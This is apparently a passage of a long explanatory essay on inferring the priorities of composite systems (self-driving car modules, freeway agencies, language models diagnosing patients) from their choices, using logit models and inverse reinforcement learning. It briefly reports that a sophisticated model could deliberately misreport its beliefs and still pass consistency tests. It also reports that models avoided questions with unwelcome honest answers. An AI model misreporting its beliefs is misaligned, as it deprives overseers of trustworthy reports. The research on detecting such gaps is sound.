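One of the remaining descriptions ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as passing when the car can't wait, creeping, waiting, and passing when the car could have waited. This is a good summary of the planner and the check together. The other ranks them as creeping when the car could have waited, waiting, passing, and creeping when the car can't wait. These priorities seem strange, but they fit all four menus, and there are no other menus of these three options that could distinguish the two descriptions. The analyst would have to look at the design documents or see what the car does with a new option, such as reversing.

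So a finer description can be a real hypothesis if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the car does makes no such predictions, because we only learn which action gets the 1 after the car has acted.

### Inferring the filter as well as the ranking

Economists have also modeled people who narrow down their options before choosing, much as the planner and safety check do together. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study choosers who apply a fixed series of criteria, each removing inferior options. Their working paper, *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2005), explains the two-step version, the "rational shortlist method", using the example of a commuter with three routes to work, not all of them open every day. The commuter first eliminates routes by traffic, then chooses by length, and can end up with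 the same loop as the car.

A shortlist of this kind must meet two conditions. If the chooser picks the same option from two menus, it must also pick that option from the two menus combined. And if it picks x over y when they are the only options, and also picks x from a larger menu that contains both, it must not pick y from any subset of that menu that includes both. The car meets both conditions.

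The car's four choices then determine most of the shortlist. Pass beats creep when they are the only two options. This must happen in the second step, because if pass removed creep in the first, the car couldn't choose creep when all three options are available, as it does. For creep to be chosen then, another option must remove pass in the first step, and only wait beats pass. Creep could beat wait in either step, and Manzini and Mariotti note a similar ambiguity in the commuter's case. The analyst reached this correct diagnosis without opening the software, but it depends on the assumption that the car applies two fixed criteria in a fixed order.

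Now suppose the car has a different safety check, which allows passing even when the car could wait. The check is slow, so the software drops "pass" whenever there are more than two options to examine. The car would choose pass over creep and pass over wait, but it would creep when all three were possible. No series of fixed criteria, however long, can produce this pattern, because pass never loses to another option one against one. A real system's choices could therefore refute the shortlist model.

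Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, model shoppers who overlook products, such as those beyond the first page of search results. An analyst could explain any purchase by claiming that the shopper overlooked everything else, so this model also needs a limit. The authors assume that removing an overlooked item doesn't change which other items the shopper considers. So if removing an unchosen item changes the shopper's choice, the shopper must have considered that item and ranked it below the one they originally chose.

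When all three options are possible, the car creeps, but when "wait" is removed, it passes. Under this model, that means the car was considering "wait" and ranks it below "creep". The four choices reveal no other ranking, because two accounts fit them and agree only that creep ranks above wait. In the first, which is how the car really works, it ranks pass over creep over wait and overlooks "pass" whenever it could wait. In the second, it ranks creep over wait over pass and overlooks "creep" when its only other option is to pass. These accounts correspond to the two descriptions that survived earlier. The car with the slow check gives the same result.

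Even someone who draws the cautious inference may be too quick to treat the filter as a mistake. The economists Bernheim and Rangel judge what is better for a person directly from that person's choices. If the person sometimes picks y when x is available and never picks x when y is available, they count y as better. By their criterion, waiting is better for the car than passing, although the planner ranks passing above waiting. Masatlioglu and colleagues object that the criterion can fail, as it does for a supermarket customer who visits only the first aisle but would have preferred something in the second.

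The safety check's developers wanted the car to wait instead of passing, so there is at least as much reason to attribute the priority of waiting over passing to the car as there is to attribute the planner's ranking to it. The detector that deleted faint pedestrians in the earlier example is more like the aisle the customer never visited, because the planner would have braked for those pedestrians. An observer can't tell these two kinds of filter apart from the choice record. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that someone might treat inattention as a reflection of preference, but say that this would require a more concrete account of how the filter works.

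A filter can also add options that aren't on the menu. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI agent that may misread the menu. If a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, the agent might read "economics" too broadly and recommend a paper from a political science journal. The agent has one strict ranking and always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu as it reads it. Its readings can be wrong in almost any way, but if one menu contains another, the agent's reading of the larger menu must contain its reading of the smaller.

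This lets us infer the agent's rankings from its choices. If the agent picks x from a menu and y from a smaller menu inside it, then y was still on the list when it picked x, so it must rank x above y. The choices fit the model exactly when these rankings never form a loop.

The car creeps when it can wait, creep or pass, so creeping must rank above passing. But it passes when it can only creep or pass, which requires the opposite ranking. Adding the option to wait switches its choice from passing to creeping, and this kind of misreading can't cause that switch.

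Even if an agent fits the model, its choices may not identify its ranking. Kops and Tsakas point out that its recommendations could all match the user's preferences while its underlying ranking differs from the user's. Under a stricter condition on how the agent reads menus, its choices would identify both its ranking and its reading of the menus, but it might still recommend something that isn't on the menu.

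### Adding up the modules' scores

The loop would disappear if the safety module scored every option and the car added those scores to the planner's, because each option would then have a single total. Q-decomposition, which Russell and Zimdars introduced in 2003, works this way for systems that learn from rewards. Each module estimates the total future reward it would get from each action, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. But the modules must measure reward on comparable scales, as Simpkins and Isbell explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

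To see why, suppose the planner gives pass 3 points, creep 2 and wait 0, while the safety module gives pass 0, creep 0.6 and wait 1. The table shows the totals with the safety scores expressed in each of three units.

| Safety scores multiplied by | Pass | Creep | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 | Pass |
| 4 | 3 | 4.4 | 4 | Creep |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 10 | Wait |

The safety module ranks waiting above creeping and creeping above passing in every row, so the multiplier makes no difference when developers test the module alone. In the whole car, the multiplier is the exchange rate between time and safety. A team that combines two ready-made modules sets this rate even if it doesn't intend to.

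Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect with a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares. One module looked for food and the other avoided a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as if another programmer had written it, the rabbit that added up the modules' estimates settled at a lower score than before. They also built an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each situation. Its own reward is 1 for finding food, 0.5 for surviving a step without food, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Rescaling the wolf module didn't affect the arbitrator's performance. There is still a tradeoff between food and safety, but it is now explicit in the arbitrator's reward.

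The problem is not specific to addition. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) applied Arrow's theorem, a famous result about voting, to modules that vote on a system's next action. Simpkins and Isbell list the five properties they wanted from a voting rule:

- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers an action, the system takes it.
- A module's preference between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
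- Multiplying a module's scores by a constant doesn't change the result.
- No module gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. Simple addition lacks the fourth, and the rabbit's arbitrator lacks the fifth because it is effectively a module that always decides.

The car's safety check isn't quite a voter in Arrow's sense, because it ranks waiting above passing but doesn't rank creeping. Its developers could remove the loop by having the check treat creeping as just as safe as waiting, and letting the planner decide only between options that the check ranks equally. The car would then rank creeping first, waiting second and passing last. But the check would determine the choice between any two options it ranked differently, so it would be a dictator in Arrow's sense. The car would also creep on the level crossing, which it didn't do before.

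A system could also require its modules to agree unanimously. *Why Subagents?* describes a committee in which each member approves a change only if it doesn't lower that member's own utility. Such a committee never accepts a series of swaps that leaves a member worse off than at the start. But its choices depend on what it already has. It may refuse to trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and also refuse the reverse trade. An analyst who knew which pizza it ended up with each time, but not which it started with, might wrongly conclude that it was inconsistent.

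Even when everyone agrees on the units, a single reward may not be able to express the goal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rewards that depend on the current step and not on the history before it. They derive the exact conditions under which one numerical reward of this kind can express a task with several objectives, and find limits to what such rewards can capture.

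### Consistency in language models

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But these were stated preferences, and the answers had no consequences.

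Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a task with a certain number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. In another, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and chose which question in each pair to answer. The questions came from ten categories, nine of which used real questions from the website Quora. In the last, each model saw 720 pairs of professional tasks from nine industries and began work on the one it chose. The team stopped this work after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) to save money, but the models didn't know that it would.

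Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all favoured "leisure" questions, which a language model had written by working backwards from essays that models produced when they could write about anything. Models agreed more in their rankings of question categories, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models, than in their rankings of industries, where it was 0.53.

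The order of the options also had a large effect. The team randomised it and estimated in Elo points how much each model favoured one position. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points on the professional tasks, so it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. On those tasks the average bias was 417 points for models that didn't reason before answering, and 101 for those that did or could.

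To measure inconsistency, Wang and colleagues counted how often a model's pairwise choices among three options formed a loop. The three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are loops, so a model that chose at random would produce a loop in a quarter of cases. A model that always took the first option in each pair would do the same, because the order of the options was random.

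More capable models produced fewer loops on the Quora-style questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and loop frequency. When the team left out the models with the largest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The evidence that more capable models are more consistent is therefore moderate for the questions and weak for the professional tasks.

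Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because choices that form loops are incoherent whatever the cause. That makes sense if we want to know how a model behaves. But if we want to know which tasks it ranks highest, a position bias is more like the car's safety check, a separate influence that can produce loops even when the model's ranking of tasks is consistent.

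Such experiments are often criticised because their results vary with the prompt. The position biases confirm this for the order of the options, and the direction of the bias can change between tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points on the questions and the first by 196 points on the professional tasks. Wording probably matters too. The models favoured well-written questions, so rewriting a question could change how often they choose it. Each experiment used a single prompt template, in English, so the study can't show how well the rankings would hold up under different instructions.

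In experiments with people, real consequences give participants a reason to choose what they want. Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the task gives a model the same reason. But this assumes that having to do the task affects the model's choice, and the experiments don't include a matched condition in which the model chooses without doing the task.

People mostly use language models inside products, which add instructions, search tools and content filters. A product built on a consistent model could produce loops if its filter removed some answers only when safer ones were available, as the car's check does. An inconsistent model could also be part of a consistent product. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the product sorts the options alphabetically before the model sees them. When the order is random, the model produces loops in a quarter of cases, but the product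 never does. Its choices follow alphabetical order, a ranking that would predict new choices very well until someone renamed the options.

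## Separating beliefs from costs in language models that diagnose patients

According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a model can satisfy the axioms of rational choice, which rule out choices that form a loop, while pursuing misaligned objectives. To judge a system's priorities, we need to estimate how heavily it weighs one outcome against another, usually with a method that comes from a study of freeways.

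### Inferring a highway agency's priorities

In 1964 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student, wanted to study how California's highway agency made decisions, using data on the freeway routes it had chosen. The economist Daniel McFadden built a statistical model for her, he recalled in *Daniel L. McFadden*, his autobiography for the 2000 Nobel prize. He based the model on a theory of choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Economists now call it the multinomial logit model and use it to study subjects ranging from commuting to marriage.

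Many people help decide where a freeway goes, so the agency that chooses the route is a composite system. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, studied what form of cost-benefit calculation would explain such an agency's routes, how the agency implicitly valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced it. He claimed only an as-if reading, in which the organisation "behaves as if it were following this decision rule", and used almost the same words in a 1975 theory paper with the same main title.

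Other researchers have since studied transport planners in similar ways. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, applied a logit model to Norwegian officials' rankings of road projects and found that costs and benefits mattered only marginally. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, compared the planned network for California's high-speed rail with alternative designs and inferred that the planners gave strong weight to political support.

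In the logit model, each option i has a loss Lᵢ, and the chooser picks it with probability

Pr(i) = exp(−Lᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ/β).

The sum covers all the options, and β measures how noisy the choices are. When β is close to zero, the chooser almost always picks the option with the smallest loss. In McFadden's version, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the noise represents what the analyst can't see, such as differences in taste, and people aren't really choosing at random. With language models, some of the noise is real randomness, because they usually generate text by sampling.

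Suppose an agency often has to choose between a cheaper route and one that costs $10 million more but spares 100 homes. If it picks each equally often, the two losses must be equal, so it behaves as if a home were worth $100,000. A second agency that put twice as much weight on both money and homes, but whose choices were twice as noisy, would choose every route exactly as often as the first, because the formula contains only the ratio of L to β. Analysts can therefore infer the dollar value of a home from the choices, but not how strongly the agency cares about money or homes. They usually set β to 1 and report only ratios of weights.

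The formula also requires that the odds of choosing one option over another never depend on what other options are available. If commuters split evenly between car and bus, and the city adds a second bus line identical to the first, the model predicts that only one third of them will drive, though about half probably still would. The model also can't describe a car that passes a van when it can only pass or creep, but creeps when it could also wait. McFadden later developed versions that relax this restriction.

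A logit model can also predict well with the wrong weights. In the early 1970s McFadden's team used one to forecast demand for BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. It predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and in 1975 BART carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%. But McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would use buses once BART opened.

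### Why one choice fits many costs

An analyst who uses the logit model must know what the chooser believed. For example, an agency that routes a freeway through a neighbourhood may care little about the homes there, or it may have underestimated how many the freeway would destroy.

Medical decisions have the same problem. Suppose a language model rules out a disease in a patient. If the model believes the patient has a 1% chance of having the disease, its choice is consistent with treating a miss as anything up to 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If it believes the chance is 10%, the limit is 9 times, and if 40%, 1.5 times.

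More data won't separate the model's beliefs from its costs. Suppose the analyst watches the model assess thousands of patients and finds that it switches from ruling out the disease to diagnosing it when 20% of similar patients are ill.

| Model's belief about patients at the switching point | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% are ill | 19 |
| 20% are ill | 4 |
| 50% are ill | 1 |

If the three models rank patients in the same order of risk, they will make the same decision about every patient, but they will respond differently to a correction. Suppose a miss really is four times as bad as a false alarm. The model in the last row exaggerates the risk and undervalues misses, and these errors cancel out, so it makes the right decisions. If its developers fixed only its beliefs, it would stop diagnosing patients whose risk was between 20% and 50%, and its decisions would get worse.

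Inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem, because the reward an analyst infers may depend on how competent they assume the system is. But an analyst can at least prompt a language model for its belief.

### Four diagnostic tasks

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same patient in another. They tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all of which are now well behind the best models.

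The models assessed short written descriptions of patients, such as a man aged 50 to 64 with a particular abnormality on an electrocardiogram. The four tasks were to decide whether a patient had structural heart disease, whether a patient had diabetes or pre-diabetes, whether a child had a fever, and whether a crying infant had colic. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the other two used probability models that clinicians had specified.

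A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The team assigned a cost to each false alarm, miss and deferral, and set the cost of a correct diagnosis to zero. If p is the probability that the patient has the condition, the expected losses are

- diagnose: (1 − p) × C_false
- rule out: p × C_miss
- defer: C_defer.

With costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a miss and 0.5 for a deferral, the best policy is to rule out the condition when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. If deferral cost more than 0.8, it would never be the best choice. The two cut-offs are enough to work out both cost ratios. Real choices don't follow the cut-offs exactly, so the team used the logit model to find the costs that made each language model's recorded choices most likely.

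The team then calculated how often the model made the best decision given its stated probability and the fitted costs. It repeated the calculation with the costs the model reported, first for the condition in general and then for the particular patient. In further tests, the team added a probability to the decision prompt, either the model's estimate from the other conversation or the true probability, and fitted the costs again.

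| Decisions that match (%) | GPT-5 minimal | GPT-5 high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported costs, general | 24.2 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 41.2 |
| Self-reported costs, for each patient | 28.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 32.4 |
| Fitted costs, baseline choices | 82.2 | 74.6 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| Fitted costs, own probability supplied | 86.9 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Fitted costs, true probability supplied | 89.8 | 99.2 | 90.6 | 98.8 |

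For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the fitted costs describe the baseline choices much better than the self-reported costs do. All the models tended to report a higher cost for misses, relative to false alarms, than their choices implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models are poor at describing the costs behind their own decisions.

The comparison slightly favors the fitted costs over the self-reported ones, because the team fitted them to the same decisions it used for scoring. The prompts also asked what the relative costs "should be", and the general prompt framed the question as help with designing a clinical decision support system. A doctor might recommend one set of priorities for a hospital and follow another when treating patients. The mismatch could therefore reflect a difference between what the models recommend and what they do, rather than a failure of self-knowledge.

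Llama's results are weaker evidence for the fitted costs. On heart disease, the costs Llama reported for each patient matched 68% of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched 49.5%. Self-reported costs did better than fitted costs in four of the 16 combinations of model and task, and three of those four were Llama's. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximises the likelihood of the choices, not the number of exact matches.

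A high score can also be uninformative, because in some settings the models almost always deferred. A very low cost of deferral fits that behaviour whatever the other costs are, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how a model weighs misses against false alarms. GPT-5 minimal's diabetes decisions matched its fitted costs 98.6% of the time and its self-reported costs 0% of the time, as we would expect if it deferred for nearly everyone.

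Deferring also may not have been a choice about costs. In the prompt, the team first asked the model whether it could make a decision, and then what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "No" to the first question as a deferral. But the baseline prompt didn't mention further tests or their cost, so "No" might only have meant that the model was unsure.

### Predicting the effects of steering

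If fitted costs describe something stable, they should help predict what a model will do after its instructions or information change. The team tested this by giving the models explicit costs to use and, in separate runs, the true probability that the patient was ill.

Instructions about costs usually moved the fitted ratios in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 high was the most likely to land near the target. GPT-5 minimal tended to fall short and Llama to overshoot, while DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

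The team then measured how much each change improved the model's decisions, scoring them against the patients' actual conditions with the instructed costs. They compared this improvement with what they would expect if the model always chose the best option given a particular set of beliefs and costs.

| Change to the prompt | Assumption behind the predicted improvement | Correlation with the actual improvement |
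|---|---|---|
| Instructed costs | The model adopts the instructed costs and keeps its stated beliefs | .56 |
| Instructed costs | The model keeps its stated beliefs and has the costs fitted to its new decisions | .91 |
| True probability | The model adopts the true probability and keeps its baseline costs | −.26 |
| True probability | The model adopts the true probability and has the costs fitted to its new decisions | .75 |

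Only the first and third rows are predictions in the ordinary sense, because the other two use decisions the model made after the change. The correlation of .56 is encouraging because it shows that the fitted costs contained real information about which models would gain most from new instructions, although the predictions account for only about 31% of the variation. Yamin and colleagues interpret the rise to .91 as a sign that the models adopted the instructed costs imperfectly. That is plausible, but some of the rise would be expected anyway, because costs fitted to a set of decisions should reproduce those decisions well.

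If each model had fixed costs and only replaced its own belief with a better one, the largest gains should have come where its beliefs had done the most damage. The correlation of −.26 clearly contradicts this prediction, as the largest gains tended, weakly, to come elsewhere. The correlation rose to .75 with refitted costs, which suggests that the implied costs had changed too.

### When another step supplies the probability

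Supplying a probability made the models defer less, so the fitted cost of deferral rose relative to the cost of a false alarm. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate from the other conversation and added no new facts about the patient.

Many composite systems pass a number from one module to another in this way. A hospital might have a risk calculator that estimates the probability of disease and a language model that reads the estimate and recommends what to do. Suppose the hospital first tests the language model alone and finds that it behaves as if a false alarm cost 1, a miss cost 2, and a deferral cost 0.1. It defers when a patient's risk is between 5% and 90%. When the hospital connects the calculator, the implied cost of deferral rises to 0.4, and the model defers only when the risk is between 20% and 60%.

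In an invented example, a thousand patients each have a 10% risk of a disease. The language model alone would have deferred for all of them, but the combined system rules out the disease in all of them, including the hundred who have it. Nobody has edited either module, and the calculator may be perfectly accurate. The team found a change in the same direction in the real system. A module's implied costs can depend on the form in which it receives information, so testing the module alone may not reveal the whole system's tradeoff.

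The fitted costs may have changed because the models acted on different beliefs, even if they didn't come to treat deferral as worse. Suppose a model states a probability of 80% when asked, but acts on a vaguer impression, closer to 50%, when it makes a decision. It defers, and an analyst who assumes it was 80% sure concludes that it assigns deferral a very low cost. When the prompt includes the 80% figure, the model acts on it and makes the diagnosis. The fitted cost of deferral then rises, although the model treats deferral as no worse than before.

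The consistency scores give this explanation some support. GPT-5 high's score rose from 74.6% to 100% when the prompt contained the model's own estimate, as if that number had replaced a belief that the analyst had measured badly. But a model that merely applied a cut-off to any number in its prompt would also score 100%. The wording may also have mattered. The prompt gave the probability as one that "has been estimated", without mentioning that the estimate was the model's own, so the model might have taken it for an expert's.

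The explanation makes no difference to the patients, but it matters to the engineers. If the problem was that the model didn't act on its belief, instructions about the cost of deferral would be the wrong fix.

### Is the stated probability the one the model acts on?

Yamin and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the stated probabilities. When they added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the fitted ratios for the baseline choices typically changed by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five answers to the same question changed the ratios by less than 2%. They also asked for the probability in a prompt that included a set of costs, in case the stakes affected the answer. The fitted ratios were broadly similar, except for Llama's.

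These checks handle random errors well, since those tend to cancel out over many patients, but they can't rule out a consistent bias, which averaging doesn't remove. If a model switches from ruling out to diagnosing at a stated probability of 20%, its implied ratio is 4. But if it always acts on half the probability it states, it actually switches at 10%, and the ratio is 9.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by most of the same team, applies a stricter test to the same four tasks and models. If a model gives each of several patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30% is really the belief behind its decisions, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the ones it doesn't. If the diagnosed patients are more likely to be ill, the model's decisions draw on information that its stated probability leaves out.

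All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were fairly small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. For those two models, using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 5% to 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. The gap was largest for heart disease and smallest for fever.

A second test checked whether models move towards diagnosis as their stated probability rises. Nine combinations of model and task clearly passed, six were borderline, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. The stated probabilities seem to be useful but incomplete measures of what the models act on.

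Even a perfect result on both tests would show only that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. According to the paper, a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass.

The tests also assume that the costs are the same for every patient. Suppose a model underestimates how much age raises the risk of heart disease, but treats a missed diagnosis as worse in older people. Among patients with the same stated probability, more of the older ones would be ill, and the model would diagnose more of them. It would fail the first test even though it had reported its belief honestly. Without the assumption, an analyst could explain any behaviour by inventing different costs for each patient, much as one can describe the broken thermostat as maximising utility. Yamin and colleagues therefore count any such pattern as part of the belief.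 This convention is reasonable, but it means that the analyst partly decides what counts as a belief and what counts as a value. Bryan Wilder, a co-author of both papers, accepts something similar in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, where he writes that he sees no way to define a model's beliefs without some standard of how a rational agent would think.

Other evidence is more favourable to stated probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models made approximately rational decisions about which contracts to accept, given their own estimates of their chances of success. Newer models also do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They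 asked 16 questions about each case and tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's belief, could explain all the answers. For the best models, one stated probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. They told a model to act above a probability of 20%, told it that a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet at four-to-one odds. By the formula for the implied cost ratio, all three should give the same threshold. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the description, and these models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Of the three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the wording made little difference to it. Their main tests didn't pass a probability from one step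 to another, so we don't know whether newer models would still become more decisive when that happens.

Their results also raise a doubt about measuring the belief in a separate conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability from one conversation still helped predict decisions in another, but a probability from the same conversation as the decision usually predicted it better. So when an engineer passes a probability from one conversation to another, the model in the second conversation might have reached a different estimate if it had reasoned about the patient itself.

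## Recovering a reward function from driving and from text

Each diagnosis in those tests was a single decision, so an analyst could compare the expected losses of three options directly. Driving is a sequence of decisions, and each one changes the options that follow. A driver who moves into the left lane now may be badly placed for a right turn ten seconds later. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends the analysis of choices to such sequences.

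Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. A state contains everything relevant about the situation, such as the car's position and speed and the shape of the road. An action might be a small change in steering or acceleration, and a transition model predicts the state it leads to. The reward is a number for taking a given action in a given state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward and the software searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. In IRL, the analyst starts with a record of states and actions and searches for a reward that would make those actions good choices.

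Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, noted that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, just as a constant utility function fits any choices. Analysts therefore add assumptions, usually that the reward depends on a few measurable features and that people choose better sequences more often than worse ones without always choosing the best.

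### Learning a driving style from human drivers

Engineers often tune a planner's reward weights by hand, which is slow. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) instead learned them with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a prototype car at Volkswagen. Their planner scores each possible trajectory (a path and speed over a short period) on 12 features. Seven describe the car's motion, including acceleration, jerk and the gap between actual and target speed. The other five describe its position on the road, such as its distance from the lane centre and the curb. The reward is minus the weighted sum of the features, so a large weight means a strong penalty.

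If f(τ) lists the features of a trajectory τ and θ lists their weights, the model of the human driver is

Pr(τ) = exp(−θ·f(τ)) / Σ exp(−θ·f(τ′)).

The sum covers every trajectory τ′ the driver could have taken. This is the logit formula again, with trajectories in place of freeway routes and the weighted sum of features as the loss. The analyst looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this approach in 2008 as maximum-entropy IRL. The formula gives the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that still reproduces the average features of the human drives, so it adds the least information beyond the record.

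Suppose a driver can pass parked cars closely or widely. On one street, passing widely takes two seconds longer, and the driver does it nine times out of ten. On another, it takes four seconds longer, and the driver does it half the time. Let c be the penalty for a close pass and d the penalty for each second of delay. On the second street the two options are equally likely, so c = 4d. On the first, the odds are nine to one, so c − 2d = ln 9, or about 2.2. Together these give d ≈ 1.1 and c ≈ 4.4, so the driver behaves as if a close pass were as bad as four seconds of delay. With data from only the first street, many pairs of values for c and d would fit equally well.

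The software finds the weights for the 12 features by trial and correction. It compares each feature's average in the human drives with the average the model predicts under the current weights. The two averages match at the best fit, so if the model predicts more jerk than the humans produced, the software raises the penalty on jerk.

The sum in the formula is the hardest part to compute because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The Volkswagen planner already generated about 4,000 candidate trajectories each time it planned, so Rosbach and colleagues summed over those. They matched each human drive to the closest candidates and dropped the stretches that the planner could not reproduce.

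Holding the planner fixed also changes what the weights mean. The team needed weights that would make this particular planner drive like a person, whatever the person's reasons for driving that way. Suppose a human slows down early for a junction beyond the planner's horizon. The junction doesn't affect the planner's choices yet, so IRL would have to explain the slowing as a dislike of speed. With a longer planning horizon, IRL wouldn't need that explanation and would infer different weights from the same driving data.

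On test roads, the learned weights brought the planner's path closer to a human driver's. When learning started from random weights, it reduced the average distance between the two paths by 73% on straight segments and 43% on curves. When it started from weights that an expert had tuned for general driving, the reductions were 22% and 4%. The drives took place in static surroundings with object recognition switched off, and the planner enforced its safety constraints separately. So the weights describe how people trade speed against smoothness and lane position, but not how they trade any of these against a pedestrian's safety.

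Later work also tried to learn the constraints. In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) used recordings of cars on a stretch of the US 101 highway and assumed they knew everything about the drivers' problem, including the reward, except what was forbidden. Their software plans the best trajectory for the known reward. If the plan contains a move unlike anything the human drivers did, the software marks that move as forbidden and plans again. With the learned constraints, a planner collided or left the road in fewer than 1% of cases.

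This method treats anything that the assumed reward fails to explain as a prohibition. If no driver passes within half a metre of another car, drivers may have an absolute rule against it or merely a strong dislike of it. These would lead to different behaviour only when every alternative is worse, for example when a driver can avoid hitting a person only by squeezing past a car. Ordinary highway recordings contain few such moments. In a jointly trained driving system, the analyst may also have no separate planner to hold fixed while estimating the reward.

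### One policy, many rewards

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one inherent difficulty of IRL is that demonstrations generally can't identify a reward robustly. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Analysts can resolve other ambiguities by watching the same agent in many different environments, provided it always acts optimally.

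Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered machines that learn what people want by watching them, and identified an ambiguity that more observation can't resolve. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and they generously assume that the observer knows it completely.

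The first result is that a policy never determines a unique pair of planner and reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

The car from the earlier example shows how different the pairs can be. Its detector deletes objects with less than a 50% chance of being a person, and its planner treats hitting a person as 99 times as bad as a needless stop. All four pairs in this table make the car brake when the chance of a person is at least 50% and drive on otherwise.

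| Reward | Planner | What a perfect planner would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a person is as bad as a needless stop | Picks the action with the highest expected reward | Brake at 0.5 and above |
| Hitting a person is as good as a needless stop, and both are better than a correct decision | Picks the action with the lowest expected reward | Brake only below 0.5 |
| Zero for everything | Follows the fixed rule "brake at 0.5 and above" | Anything |
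| Hitting a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop | Picks the action with the highest expected reward, but overlooks objects below 0.5 | Brake at 0.01 and above |

The last row describes how the car really works. If an engineer tried to improve the car by giving its inferred reward to a better planner, the last row would produce a much safer car, the top row would produce no change, and the second row would produce a dangerous car. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this warning. Without information about the reward, any policy a machine follows will, under some possible reward, fall short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

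Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue in steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy with a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
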